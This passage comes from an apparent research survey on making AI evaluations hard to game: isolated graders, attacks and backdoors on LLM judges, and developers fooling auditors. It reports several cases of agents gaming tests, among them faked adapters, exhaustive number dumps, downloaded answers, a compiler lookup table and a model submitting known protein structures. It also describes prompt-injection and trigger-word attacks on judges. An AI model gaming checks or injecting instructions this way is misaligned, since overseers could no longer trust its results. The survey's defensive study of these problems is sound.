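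| Stopped by the model's own safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed, rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 180 |

The safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, usually before the attacker had built anything, so those attempts provide no evidence about SplitBench. Of the 307 completed attempts, 64 passed. When the grading code was available, SplitBench rejected 75% of completed attempts.

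Weak tests accounted for 47 of the 64 passes, spread over 34 tasks. One task is to count the tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote down every number below ten million. Another task is to write a filter that removes scripts from web pages, and the attacker passed with a filter that refused to process any page containing a script. When the researchers sent the 47 submissions to the original graders, 40 also passed.

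The three faked implementations were possible because the adapter has to load the agent's code. In one task, the agent was supposed to make a library reject headers containing line breaks. The attacker left the library unchanged and replaced part of the adapter with code that checked for line breaks and reported a rejection when it found one. The grader received the right values and had no way to trace their source. In one of the two conversion errors, someone had left the answer to a chess problem in a comment in the grading code.

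These results support the design, but the experiment had some gaps. The attacker made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. The researchers also told it not to escape its container or attack SplitBench's network controls, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. They reviewed the container and network controls themselves, but the experiment did not test them.

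SplitBench makes an exception to the rule about values in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, where it accepts the original test program's report on whether the agent broke existing features. Checking thousands of these older tests by value would have taken a lot of resources. An agent cannot pass by forging this report alone, because SplitBench still checks the new feature properly. But an agent that adds the feature and damages something else could hide the damage by forging the report.

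A less strict version of the same idea is now available for ordinary benchmarks. In late 2026, Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks, added a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted account inside the verifier. The expected answers stay in the same container, protected by file permissions, and each task's author decides whether to use the tool. This takes less work than a full conversion, but its security depends on the container's settings and on every author using the tool correctly.

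### Checks made from outside the sandbox

Some graders have to inspect the agent's environment, for instance to check whether the agent replaced a tool. An inspection program that runs inside the sandbox is unreliable if the agent can change it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Avalon-M1*, where they trained a model in 147 task environments. Their agents had administrator rights inside the sandbox, except for some powers such as changing the clock. The team therefore trusted only the gVisor kernel and services outside the sandbox.

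The expected answers stay on an outside server. Before the agent starts, the server records when each tool and test input last changed, and it compares these with the current times before giving credit. Linux keeps both a modification time, which an agent can reset to hide an edit, and a change time, which it cannot reset without control of the clock.

The server still has to get the list of files from programs inside the sandbox. If an agent replaced several of those programs in a coordinated way, they could return a false list. Zarov and colleagues had not seen this happen, and they keep a record outside the sandbox of every command, which would help them detect it.

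They also rejected several repairs that seem safer at first. Recording a hash of the inspection tools does not help, because other tools in the same sandbox would calculate the hash. Moving all grading to the server would protect it from changes in the sandbox, but it would also put the agent's code next to the expected answers. Refusing to grade whenever a protective layer fails would let an agent escape a bad grade by breaking that layer.

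One failure shows why testers should confirm that a protection is running. An agent was asked to write a database server in Rust, but its Rust program just started a server written in Python. An inner sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but it had never worked under gVisor, the outer sandbox, and the grader had run without it and given no warning. The team now checks each program when building it and rejects any that could start another program.

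Keeping the answers on a server also doesn't help if the server reveals them. In 60 environments, the agent received some form of the expected answer through feedback, extra data attached to a result, or an error message. One benchmark returned the names of all its hidden tests after each failed attempt. The repaired environments report only the score, simple counts and whether the answer was correct.

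### Exposed paths and used paths

A tester who finds a weakness in a benchmark also needs to know which existing scores it affected. BenchShield, the checking system from Zheng and colleagues, treats whether a weakness exists and which scores it affected as separate questions. It follows each run through six stages: setting up, letting the agent work, handing over the files, calculating the result, collecting the score, and releasing logs or feedback. It models this process with seven integrity dimensions.

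| Dimension | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected data, such as hidden tests. |
| Authority | The agent cannot control the grader's files or settings. |
| Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader. |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader. |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as a pass. |
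| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files do not reveal protected data or affect later runs. |
| Semantic adequacy | A pass means that the agent did the intended task. |

Software can check the first six from records of the run. Semantic adequacy requires a judgement about meaning, so BenchShield sends the relevant evidence to language models and keeps their assessments separate from the recorded facts. The researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a simplified system, to confirm that their rules catch bad states and still allow an honest run. This does not show that a real benchmark enforces those rules.

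Before a run, BenchShield scans the task files for exposed paths, which are ways an agent could improperly influence its score. During the run, it records whether the agent takes one. For example, one task required agents to group telecom records by customer, and the correct groupings were available online. One agent worked them out from the records, and another downloaded them. Both received full marks, so a warning about the task would have been justified, but only the second agent had cheated.

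BenchShield therefore gives one of four verdicts. "Checked" means the run satisfied the rules, and "VectorExposed" means the task has a weakness but the run shows no sign that the agent exploited it. "AgentViolation" means the agent used or tried to use a forbidden path. "Inconclusive" means important evidence is missing or contradictory.

In a test on 144 runs, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121, an accuracy of 96%. It wrongly flagged three honest agents and classed two deliberate exploits as mere exposure. It did not mark any exploit as "Checked". Counting the 18 inconclusive cases as misses would lower its accuracy to 84%. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time, which suggests that the records kept outside the agent's control made a large difference.

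The exploit runs were replays of known attacks, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. They came from the 456 runs behind the study's 69% figure, which is not a general cheating rate because the runs were selected. In these runs, agents typically first tried to cheat about 60% of the way through, after doing some legitimate work, so inspecting the starting files would not reveal which agents went on to cheat.

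Zheng and colleagues also used the collection to estimate which attacks different kinds of isolation would have prevented. A separate verifier would have closed the known routes in 82–95% of the affected tasks for each of the first four dimensions. Hiding the grader's files alone would have achieved most of the gain for observation. Blocking the network would have closed about 2% of the routes. No kind of isolation would have improved failure handling or semantic adequacy.

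The estimate of 82–95% covers only attacks that agents had already made, because Zheng and colleagues did not let the agents look for new ones after separation. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, an attacker who could read the verifier's code still succeeded 96.1% of the time after separation. Separation therefore blocks most of the easy attacks, but the estimate should not reassure a tester whose agents can study the verifier and change their approach.

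### A working set-up

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a test by the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, combines several of these defences. It measured whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. Each agent had 12 hours, a graphics processor and training data, and the tool it built then had to perform well on a separate test.

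The agent and the scorer run in separate pods, which are groups of containers that Kubernetes manages as units. The hidden test data and scoring code are in the scorer's pod, where the agent cannot reach them. The agent's pod can contact only approved sites for installing packages, and the scorer's pod has no network connection.

When the time is up, the harness stops the agent and all its background programs so that none can keep improving the model after the deadline. The scorer then runs the submitted tool under a restricted account that cannot read the answers. Before calculating the score, the scorer stops any programs the tool has left running. For one of the three tools, RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures, the submitted code saves its designs to files and a separate trusted program scores them.

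To stop a tool from rewriting itself during scoring, the scorer also compares hashes of the submitted files from before and after the test and rejects the submission if they differ. The set-up is similar to SplitBench in principle, although the restricted account and the final calculation share a pod. The study measures the agents' abilities and does not report how well the set-up resists a determined attack.

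Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores without doing the task, which was to train a model that generates new protein structures. In all six of its attempts, it submitted a table of known structures instead, and 86–98% of its results were nearly identical to entries in a public database. It scored between 89.5% and 105.3% of the original tool's result. The scorer worked correctly, but its main measure only checked whether a protein could fold into the proposed shape, and known structures pass that check because real proteins already fold into them.

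The researchers noticed because they also compared the results with known structures. They did not count these attempts as successful reproductions. If they had reported only the main score, GPT-5.6 Sol would have appeared to match the original tool.

### Faults that separation leaves

Separating the grader from the agent is effective against agents that edit tests, replace tools, forge reports or leave something behind to affect the next test. It works best when the grader never shares an environment with the agent's code. Separation does not fix weak tests, which are now the most common way to get past a well-separated grader.

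Hiding a test's answers does not protect it if the agent can calculate them in advance. In one environment used by Zarov and colleagues, agents had to write a compiler. The test programs were visible, and a working compiler was available in the sandbox for another purpose. One agent used that compiler to produce the correct outputs and stored them in a table. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs to catch this, but the table still worked for all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

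Larger changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time, and writing new programs for every test would remove the problem. An easier step is to extend the empty-answer check to constant and random answers, which should also score close to zero. In a graphics task from the same project, an error was the correct result for 93% of the visible cases in one category, and a program that always reported an error earned most of the score there.

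Containers cannot stop an agent from using published answers it learned in training. Blocking one source of answers may also lead agents to look for another. After Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from one benchmark's files, 24 of 66 runs in an audit fetched the repository or the official fix from GitHub. Those runs averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Network rules can block these downloads, but a benchmark needs unpublished test cases if its answers may already be in the training data.

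The isolation can also fail. SplitBench runs on Docker, and Houlamy and colleagues assume that agents cannot escape its containers. A kernel flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 would defeat every boundary in the system, including the one around the expected answers. Testers can reduce this risk by running the same design in microVMs, which would isolate the agent from the grader more strongly. MicroVMs would not stop the grader from passing a file that contains every number below ten million.

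## When another model does the grading

An agent's programs can't reach a grader that runs in its own container, but a judge model still has to read what the agent wrote. Testers use judge models when code can't check whether an answer is good, for example to decide whether a summary is faithful or a chatbot's reply is harmful.

### From prompt to score

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the text to grade, C is the context and R is the result. The context usually contains the judge's role, the criteria and the format for the verdict, and sometimes a few graded examples. If the question has a known answer, the context may include that too. The harness puts this context and the evaluated system's answer into one prompt and sends it to the judge.

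The judge replies in text, often with an explanation followed by a verdict, such as a number from 1 to 10, a yes or no, or the better of two answers. A short program finds the verdict and turns it into a score. Some harnesses instead average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If a judge gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4.

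The judge receives the tester's instructions and the answer as one stream of text. A well-written program can send commands and data to a database separately, so the database never runs the data as commands. A language model has no such barrier. It has learned, imperfectly, which parts of its input to treat as instructions, so an instruction inside an answer can compete with the tester's own. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* lists this as one of its eight classes of flaw. Signatures don't help, because the hostile text is part of a genuine submission from an authorized person, a point made in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

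### Instructions hidden in an answer

Early work showed that an attacker can raise a grader's scores by adding a few words to a text. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched word by word for a phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. Four words raised a small model's average rating of summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and its rating of chat replies from 2.93 to 4.63. Some of the phrases also worked on larger models, including GPT-3.5. Such phrases had much less effect when the small model compared two texts, raising the attacked text's chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%.

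Li, Xu and colleagues tested newer judges and more direct attacks. They took deliberately poor answers, which people had checked, and added text meant to override the grading criteria or imitate a finished evaluation. The strongest of their 15 attacks combined several of these techniques. On translation tasks, it raised the poor answer's score in about 95% of cases. When the judges had to choose between the poor answer and a good one, they failed to choose the good one 51% of the time. That figure includes any mistakes they would have made without an attack.

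The 95% figure includes any rise in score that the answer's quality doesn't explain, so a move from 2 to 3 out of 10 counts as a successful attack even if the pass mark is 7. The size of the rise matters more to a tester. Across seven attacks, GPT-5's scores rose in 83% of cases, but by only about 1.2 points on average. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, one attack added about 8.6 points.

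The wording of the judge's prompt also made a large difference. Under one attack, the small model Mistral-7B failed to prefer the good translation 38% of the time with one common template and 96% of the time with another. A template that Li, Xu and colleagues optimized against that attack reduced the failure rate to 14%. A robustness result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

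Crude instructions now mostly fail against the newest models. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models as safety judges, which decide whether to block a request or flag an email. Telling the judges to ignore their task, or giving them an excuse for a harmful request, reversed at most 6% of their decisions to block.

Forged evidence worked better when the task called for an overall judgement. In phishing detection, the attackers added fake results from earlier security checks to the emails. GPT-6 Astra then passed 33% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28%, and the GLM models passed 8–11%. A judge that grades essays or reports may have the same weakness, because it also has to weigh many cues at once.

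People already try this outside the laboratory. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a *Nature* report on scientific papers that contained instructions to AI reviewers, written in white text on a white background. The organizers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now treat such hidden instructions as research misconduct.

### Answers with no content

A judge can also pass an answer that contains no instruction and no attempt at the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their model had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

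The researchers then tested a range of judges on questions from five sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and one of ten empty responses, which included a blank space, a colon and several stock openings. The judge had to say whether the response matched the correct answer, and since none of the responses contained an answer, every pass was an error.

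| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Worst case | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not reported |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not reported |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when they always agree. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary answers but passed two-thirds of the empty ones. Ordinary answers almost never consist of a single colon, so comparing its grades with human ones could not reveal this problem.

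All these judges are now old, and their rates probably don't apply to current models, but we can still learn from the repair. Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B by retraining a small Qwen model on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong. Before retraining, its average false-pass rate was 12.6%. An earlier version trained only on the graded answers had a rate of 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader. Adding the opening sentences mainly reduced the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

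Even a low false-pass rate can be a problem if a developer uses the judge to train a model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as J = r + B + ε, where r is the answer's true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. The noise averages out over many answers, but training can keep increasing B, for instance by making answers longer or more flattering.

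In an example from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model writes a certain type of empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of those, so 0.4% of all answers earn a false reward. In the study's set-up, that was about one per training step, or 300 over the whole run. An earlier experiment in the study suggested that this was enough for the model to learn the exploit.

### Judges altered in training

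An attacker who can influence a judge's training can make it favour answers that contain a secret signal. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Mistral-7B to rate answers from 1 to 5. In 10% of the training examples, they inserted a rare nonsense word and changed the rating to 5. They trained a second model to include that word in all its answers, then had the judge grade that model's answers to 80 test questions.

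A clean judge gave answers containing the secret word an average of 1.51, and the altered judge gave them 4.90. The share with top marks rose from zero to 94%. On answers without the secret word, the altered judge gave the same rating as GPT-4o-mini 45% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the clean judge. A tester who compared only ratings of these ordinary answers would have seen nothing wrong, although agreement did fall when the trigger was subtler, such as an unusual writing style.

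An attacker who controls the whole training set needs less data than this. With 1% of the examples altered, the judge still gave top marks 81% of the time. An attacker who could only publish text and hope the judge's developer collected it did far worse. For that attacker, the nonsense word raised the average score from 1.31 to 2.33, and the subtler signals did not raise it.

Tong and colleagues tried to repair two poisoned judges by averaging their weights. They had trained both from the same base model, but for different grading formats. The merged judge gave the marked answers an average score of 1.62 and never gave them top marks. Merging did not undo the smaller effect of the weaker attack. It also requires access to the weights, so a tester who rents a commercial judge has to rely on its provider.

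### Cleaning the judge's input

An obvious defence is to mark where the answer starts and ends. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on translation tasks.

| Defence | Attack success with the defence | Change in percentage points | Ordinary grading preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around the answer | 61% | +1 | 93% |
| Structured fields | 60% | −6 | 84% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 28% | −32 | 43% |
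| Language model that looks for attacks | 27% | −32 | 67% |
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 17% | −43 | 30% |

Markers had no clear benefit. Structured fields, which separate the tester's instructions from the answer and filter out imitation markers, helped a little. The judges had not been trained to respect the fields, so a purpose-built system might do better. The stronger defences damaged honest grading. Even the detecting model, which had the best overall balance, rejected a third of harmless inputs. None of the attackers adapted to the defences, so the attack success rates measured against them may be too low.

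Giving the judge less text can reduce false passes. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false-pass rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On one set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs the question to grade such answers properly.

The harness can also send the judge only the final answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the harness extracts the answer from a marked box, but if there is no box, it sends the last 1,000 characters of the response. An empty phrase without a box therefore reaches the judge unchanged. Recording a failure when the box is missing would prevent this, though an attacker could still put the phrase in the box.

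*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes removing hidden text, comments and invisible characters from documents before the judge sees them. The system would keep hashes of the original and cleaned versions and log anything suspicious, so an auditor could check what it removed. The paper reports no measured results for this design, which would not remove misleading sentences from the visible text.

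### Other judges, known answers and code

Asking the same judge several times is an unreliable defence. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. The average false-pass rate for empty answers fell from 67% to 51% for the large Qwen model but rose from 13% to 40% for the small one. Repetition is still useful for measuring noise. In the study by Li, Huang and colleagues, the general-purpose models changed 4–9% of their verdicts when given the same input again.

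A committee of judge models is harder to attack than a single judge, but its members' errors are far from independent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded 39% of the time against a committee of three judges and 74% of the time against the most vulnerable single judge, though this is not a matched comparison. Between open models, 51–63% of attacks that worked on one also worked on another.

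A known-answer check targets attacks that work whatever the right answer is, which *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (2025) calls blind attacks. The tester has the judge grade each response twice, once against the correct answer and once against a false one. If the response passes both times, the judge isn't comparing it with the answer it was given. The check doubles the amount of grading and only works for questions with a definite answer. Testers can also extend the empty-answer check to the judge by mixing known-bad responses into every batch.

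Code is immune to persuasion because it doesn't interpret the answer as language. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends fixed, repeatable code checks for agents that improve themselves. But code can be worse at ordinary grading. Zhao and colleagues report that on one public test of graders, a rule-based mathematics checker was right 67% of the time and o1 was right 96%. The checker presumably rejected correct answers in forms it wasn't written to handle. Testers can ask for a strict answer format, use code to check whatever it can calculate or run, and leave only the rest to a judge.

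### Estimating a judge's errors from human labels

Comparing a judge with human labels is only informative if the labelled answers resemble the ones the judge will grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code repositories used to tune it, but only 52% of the time on the full set of 54. New attacks can also produce answers unlike the labelled ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that when a new method of provoking harmful replies has a higher reported success rate, it may only be better at fooling the judge.

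Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 answers and people label 500 of them, chosen at random. They find 300 right answers and 200 wrong ones. The judge passed 10 of the wrong answers, so its estimated false-pass rate is 10 / 200 = 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. It also failed 10 of the right answers, so it agreed with people on 480 of the 500, or 96%.

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 answers contain an attack that always fools the judge. Each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the sample contains one on average. The chance that it contains none is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Even if one appears, it may look like an ordinary mistake. People would have to label about 1,400 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

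Twenty answers are only 0.2% of the total, but they can decide the result if they come from the hardest tasks. People should also read every passing answer on those tasks, and any answer that is suspiciously short or on which the judge and a code check disagree. Testers still need the random sample to estimate the overall false-pass rate, because answers chosen for looking suspicious will probably include a higher share of false passes than the rest.

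## When the developer under assessment distorts the test

The developer usually controls the system that an outside evaluator is testing and can often see the questions as they arrive. Even if the grading is accurate, the developer can distort the results by recognizing test queries and handling them differently, submitting a different model from the one customers use, or testing many versions privately and publishing only the best score. Hashing the harness or isolating the grader does not prevent any of this, because the evaluator's own software is working correctly.

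### The searches regulators were running

A well-documented case involves advertising rather than an AI model. Meta runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search its ads by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to check how well the company dealt with scams. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most often to find fraudulent ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked like scams. By the end, they had gone four days without finding any. The aim, according to the documents, was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

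Meta responded that this was not misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms. The deletions were real, and the documents do not show Meta giving regulators false search results. But a regulator who treated those searches as a fair sample would have overestimated the improvement elsewhere on the platforms. Meta also changed its systems to recheck every ad that appeared in a new library search, so a regulator's search could trigger a clean-up.

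### How a model can fool LIME and SHAP

Auditors use explanation tools to find out which facts about a person influenced a model's decision. The two most common are LIME and SHAP. To explain a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, both tools make many altered copies of the defendant's record and run the model on each one. LIME adds random noise to the entries, while SHAP replaces some of them with values from a set of comparison records. Each tool then fits a simple formula to the predictions, which gives every entry a weight. If changing the defendant's race changes the prediction a lot, race gets a large weight.

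Many of the altered copies don't resemble real people. Noise can, for instance, give a defendant 2.4 previous convictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building a model e with two rules:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased rule and ψ is a harmless one. The model switches between them using a detector, an ordinary classifier that the researchers trained on real records and altered copies. As a result, the model mostly applies the biased rule to real people and the harmless one to the explanation tool's queries.

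The researchers tried this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), statistics on 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applications. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and the size of the repayments relative to income in the third. The first three numeric columns show how often the attack kept race or gender from ranking as the most important feature.

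| Dataset | LIME | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Real cases where the SHAP attack model followed the biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and zero afterwards. SHAP was harder to fool with two harmless features because its weights must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature explains that difference, SHAP tends to spread the weight over several, including race.

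The models designed to fool LIME followed the biased rule in every real case. Those designed to fool SHAP followed it less reliably, because the detector misclassified some real records as altered. A company using the SHAP attack would therefore have to give up some of its discrimination to hide the rest.

Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who uses both without saying so in advance has some protection. Changing the settings of either tool gave almost no protection.

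The researchers built these biased models themselves, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible, not that any company has used it. The biased rules were also crude enough that an auditor could have exposed them by comparing outcomes for different races, without any explanation tool. The attack matters more when outcomes might differ between groups for legitimate reasons and the auditor relies on the explanation to learn whether the model used race directly.

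### Defences, and an attack that leaves the model alone

One defence is to look for the second rule. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compared a model's answers on altered copies with its answers on the most similar real records. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model treats the copies differently. On the same three datasets, this method detected every attack without false alarms. For SHAP, any alarm threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked, but for LIME the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor who had to set the threshold in advance on new data could easily miss such a narrow range.

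Carmichael and Scheirer also replaced the suspicious copies with newly generated ones, which made race visible again in the COMPAS explanations. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) instead combined LIME and SHAP in *SHLIME*, and found that some combinations revealed bias substantially better than either tool alone.

A more direct solution is to stop using artificial inputs. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only real inputs and the system's answers to them. It fits one simple model to the whole dataset while randomly hiding features, to measure how much each feature helps predict the answers. In each of ten experiments with models disguised in the same way, the method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases, and in six experiments it did so in every case. In almost every experiment, LIME and SHAP did so in 5% of cases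 or fewer. However, the method shows only that a feature predicts the system's answers, so a lender that relies on postcodes could appear to rely on race if the two are closely related.

Auditors can also be misled when the model has only one rule. SHAP needs comparison data, and *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that supplies only a sample of its records for privacy reasons. The company favours records that make the sensitive feature look unimportant, while keeping the model's predictions for the sample close to those for the full dataset.

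In 46 attacks on four datasets, manipulating the sample typically reduced the apparent importance of the sensitive feature by about 90% on two datasets and 50% on the other two. The auditor had the model's predictions for every record and used statistical tests to check the sample, but consistently failed to detect the fraud. A search for a hidden second rule would also have found nothing. The attack works because the company chooses the sample, so the auditor should choose the records at random instead.

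*The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes attacks that slightly shuffle the model's output scores. These attacks can distort both fairness measures and SHAP explanations, even if the attacker does not know how the underlying data is distributed.

### Different answers for auditors and users

A fairness audit can compare outcomes without using explanations. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, d = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of two groups that get a favourable decision. Suppose an auditor sends a lender applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the lender's model would approve 60 of the men and 48 of the women. The gap is 30% − 24% = 6 percentage points. If the auditor tolerates 5 points, the lender fails. But if the lender recognizes the audit, it can approve two more women, which reduces the gap to 5 points, and pass without changing how it treats real customers.

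*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company must change at least (|d| − ε) × n answers to pass, where d is the gap between the groups, ε is the tolerated gap and n is the size of the smaller group. The lender would have to change at least (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2 answers. With only 40 women in the audit, one changed answer would be enough, so audits of small minorities are the easiest to manipulate.

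The two changed answers look like any other answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only one audit interface cannot detect manipulation if the manipulated answers meet the fairness threshold. A pass then shows only that the interface complies, and the auditor needs a second source of information about how the company treats its customers.

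The auditor could include a few check queries whose true answers it already knows, for example from sending the same queries to the lender's public service. If the company changes m of n answers, the chance that k check queries expose it is 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, where q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a check query. With two changes among 400 answers, five check queries and q = 0.8, the chance is only 2%.

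An auditor can also check answers against general knowledge about which ones are plausible, as in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025). This works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects, since it could otherwise adjust its answers to match. The auditor also has to allow for ordinary errors to avoid accusing an honest company.

### Hidden audit questions and later changes

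Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of questions. The company might answer 2,000 questions and commit to its answers before the auditor retrieves 400 of them. The auditor would use private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading a database entry without revealing which entry it is. The company therefore cannot tailor its answers to the 400 questions that count, or change its answers later. Each retrieval from a one-gibibyte database took about 0.12 seconds, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle.

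The researchers calculated the effect of hiding the questions for datasets on credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. It often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. In the hate speech data, where the smallest group made up only 8% of the cases, the chance of detection remained very small even with 50 check queries.

The doubling is probably optimistic, because it assumes the company changes enough answers to have a high chance of passing. If the company accepted roughly even odds, it would only have to reduce the gap in the whole set to the tolerated level. It would then change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so check queries would be no more likely to catch it.

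A company can also answer honestly during the audit and switch models afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the new model must repeat the old answers to the audit questions, because the auditor could ask them again. If the company's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the auditor learns nothing from those answers about how the new model responds to other questions. No strategy for choosing questions can then do better than random sampling.

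This theorem covers models that make yes-or-no decisions. In experiments with common models of this kind, the more flexible ones were also harder to audit reliably. The researchers hope to persuade regulators to demand more access to a model than the ability to ask it questions. Auditors can also keep sending new questions after the audit, provided the company can't tell these from ordinary customers' questions.

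### A different model behind the API

Outside evaluators usually test a commercial language model through its API, the interface through which other programs send it prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that whoever runs the computers could in theory pretend to run one program while running another. The model's owner also sees the prompts in plain text, so it could easily recognize a sudden batch of benchmark questions from a testing institute's account.

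The evaluator can look for a substitution by sending the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and comparing the replies. Language models often give different replies to the same prompt, so the evaluator has to compare rates across many prompts. Suppose the tested version gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts and the public version to 4%. With 1,000 prompts for each version, the expected difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. With 100 prompts each, it is only 0.8 times the standard error, which would be weak evidence. A company that switched models only for rare requests, such as questions about weapons, could still go undetected if the evaluator used everyday prompts.

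Even a clear difference does not prove deception, because companies update their models and add filters, and evaluators sometimes ask for a version without safeguards. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree in advance on the exact version and settings, and on how the developer will announce changes. An unexplained difference would then suggest that the developer broke the agreement, though perhaps by mistake.

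### Comparing the remedies

Unannounced queries stop a company from preparing for a particular date, but the company can still recognize them. In the scenario that Carmichael and Scheirer studied, the company did not know when an audit would happen, but its attack still worked because the altered records in the queries looked artificial. Unannounced tests therefore also need realistic inputs.

Evaluators can also hide their identity by using ordinary user accounts. This works best when they spread queries over many accounts and several weeks, since one account sending thousands of unusual prompts stands out. But these accounts give access only to what customers can use, so an evaluator who needs an unreleased model, or one without its filters, has to ask the developer.

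Comparison with live behaviour is harder to evade because the company would have to change what its customers receive. An auditor can also make this comparison without sending any queries. In an audit of Amazon's product recommendations, the news organization The Markup trained a model to imitate the system and then studied the imitation. Rawal and colleagues found that several imitations had similar accuracy, between 69% and 72%, but produced different explanations, so a company could dispute a finding by pointing to a different imitation. When they analysed the recorded recommendations directly, they found that it mattered whether Amazon itself sold the product, which the earlier analysis had missed.

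Live records are less useful for dangers that rarely arise in ordinary use. They can also mislead if the company knows which records the auditor will examine, as Meta did with its Ad Library, so an auditor should sample them unpredictably.

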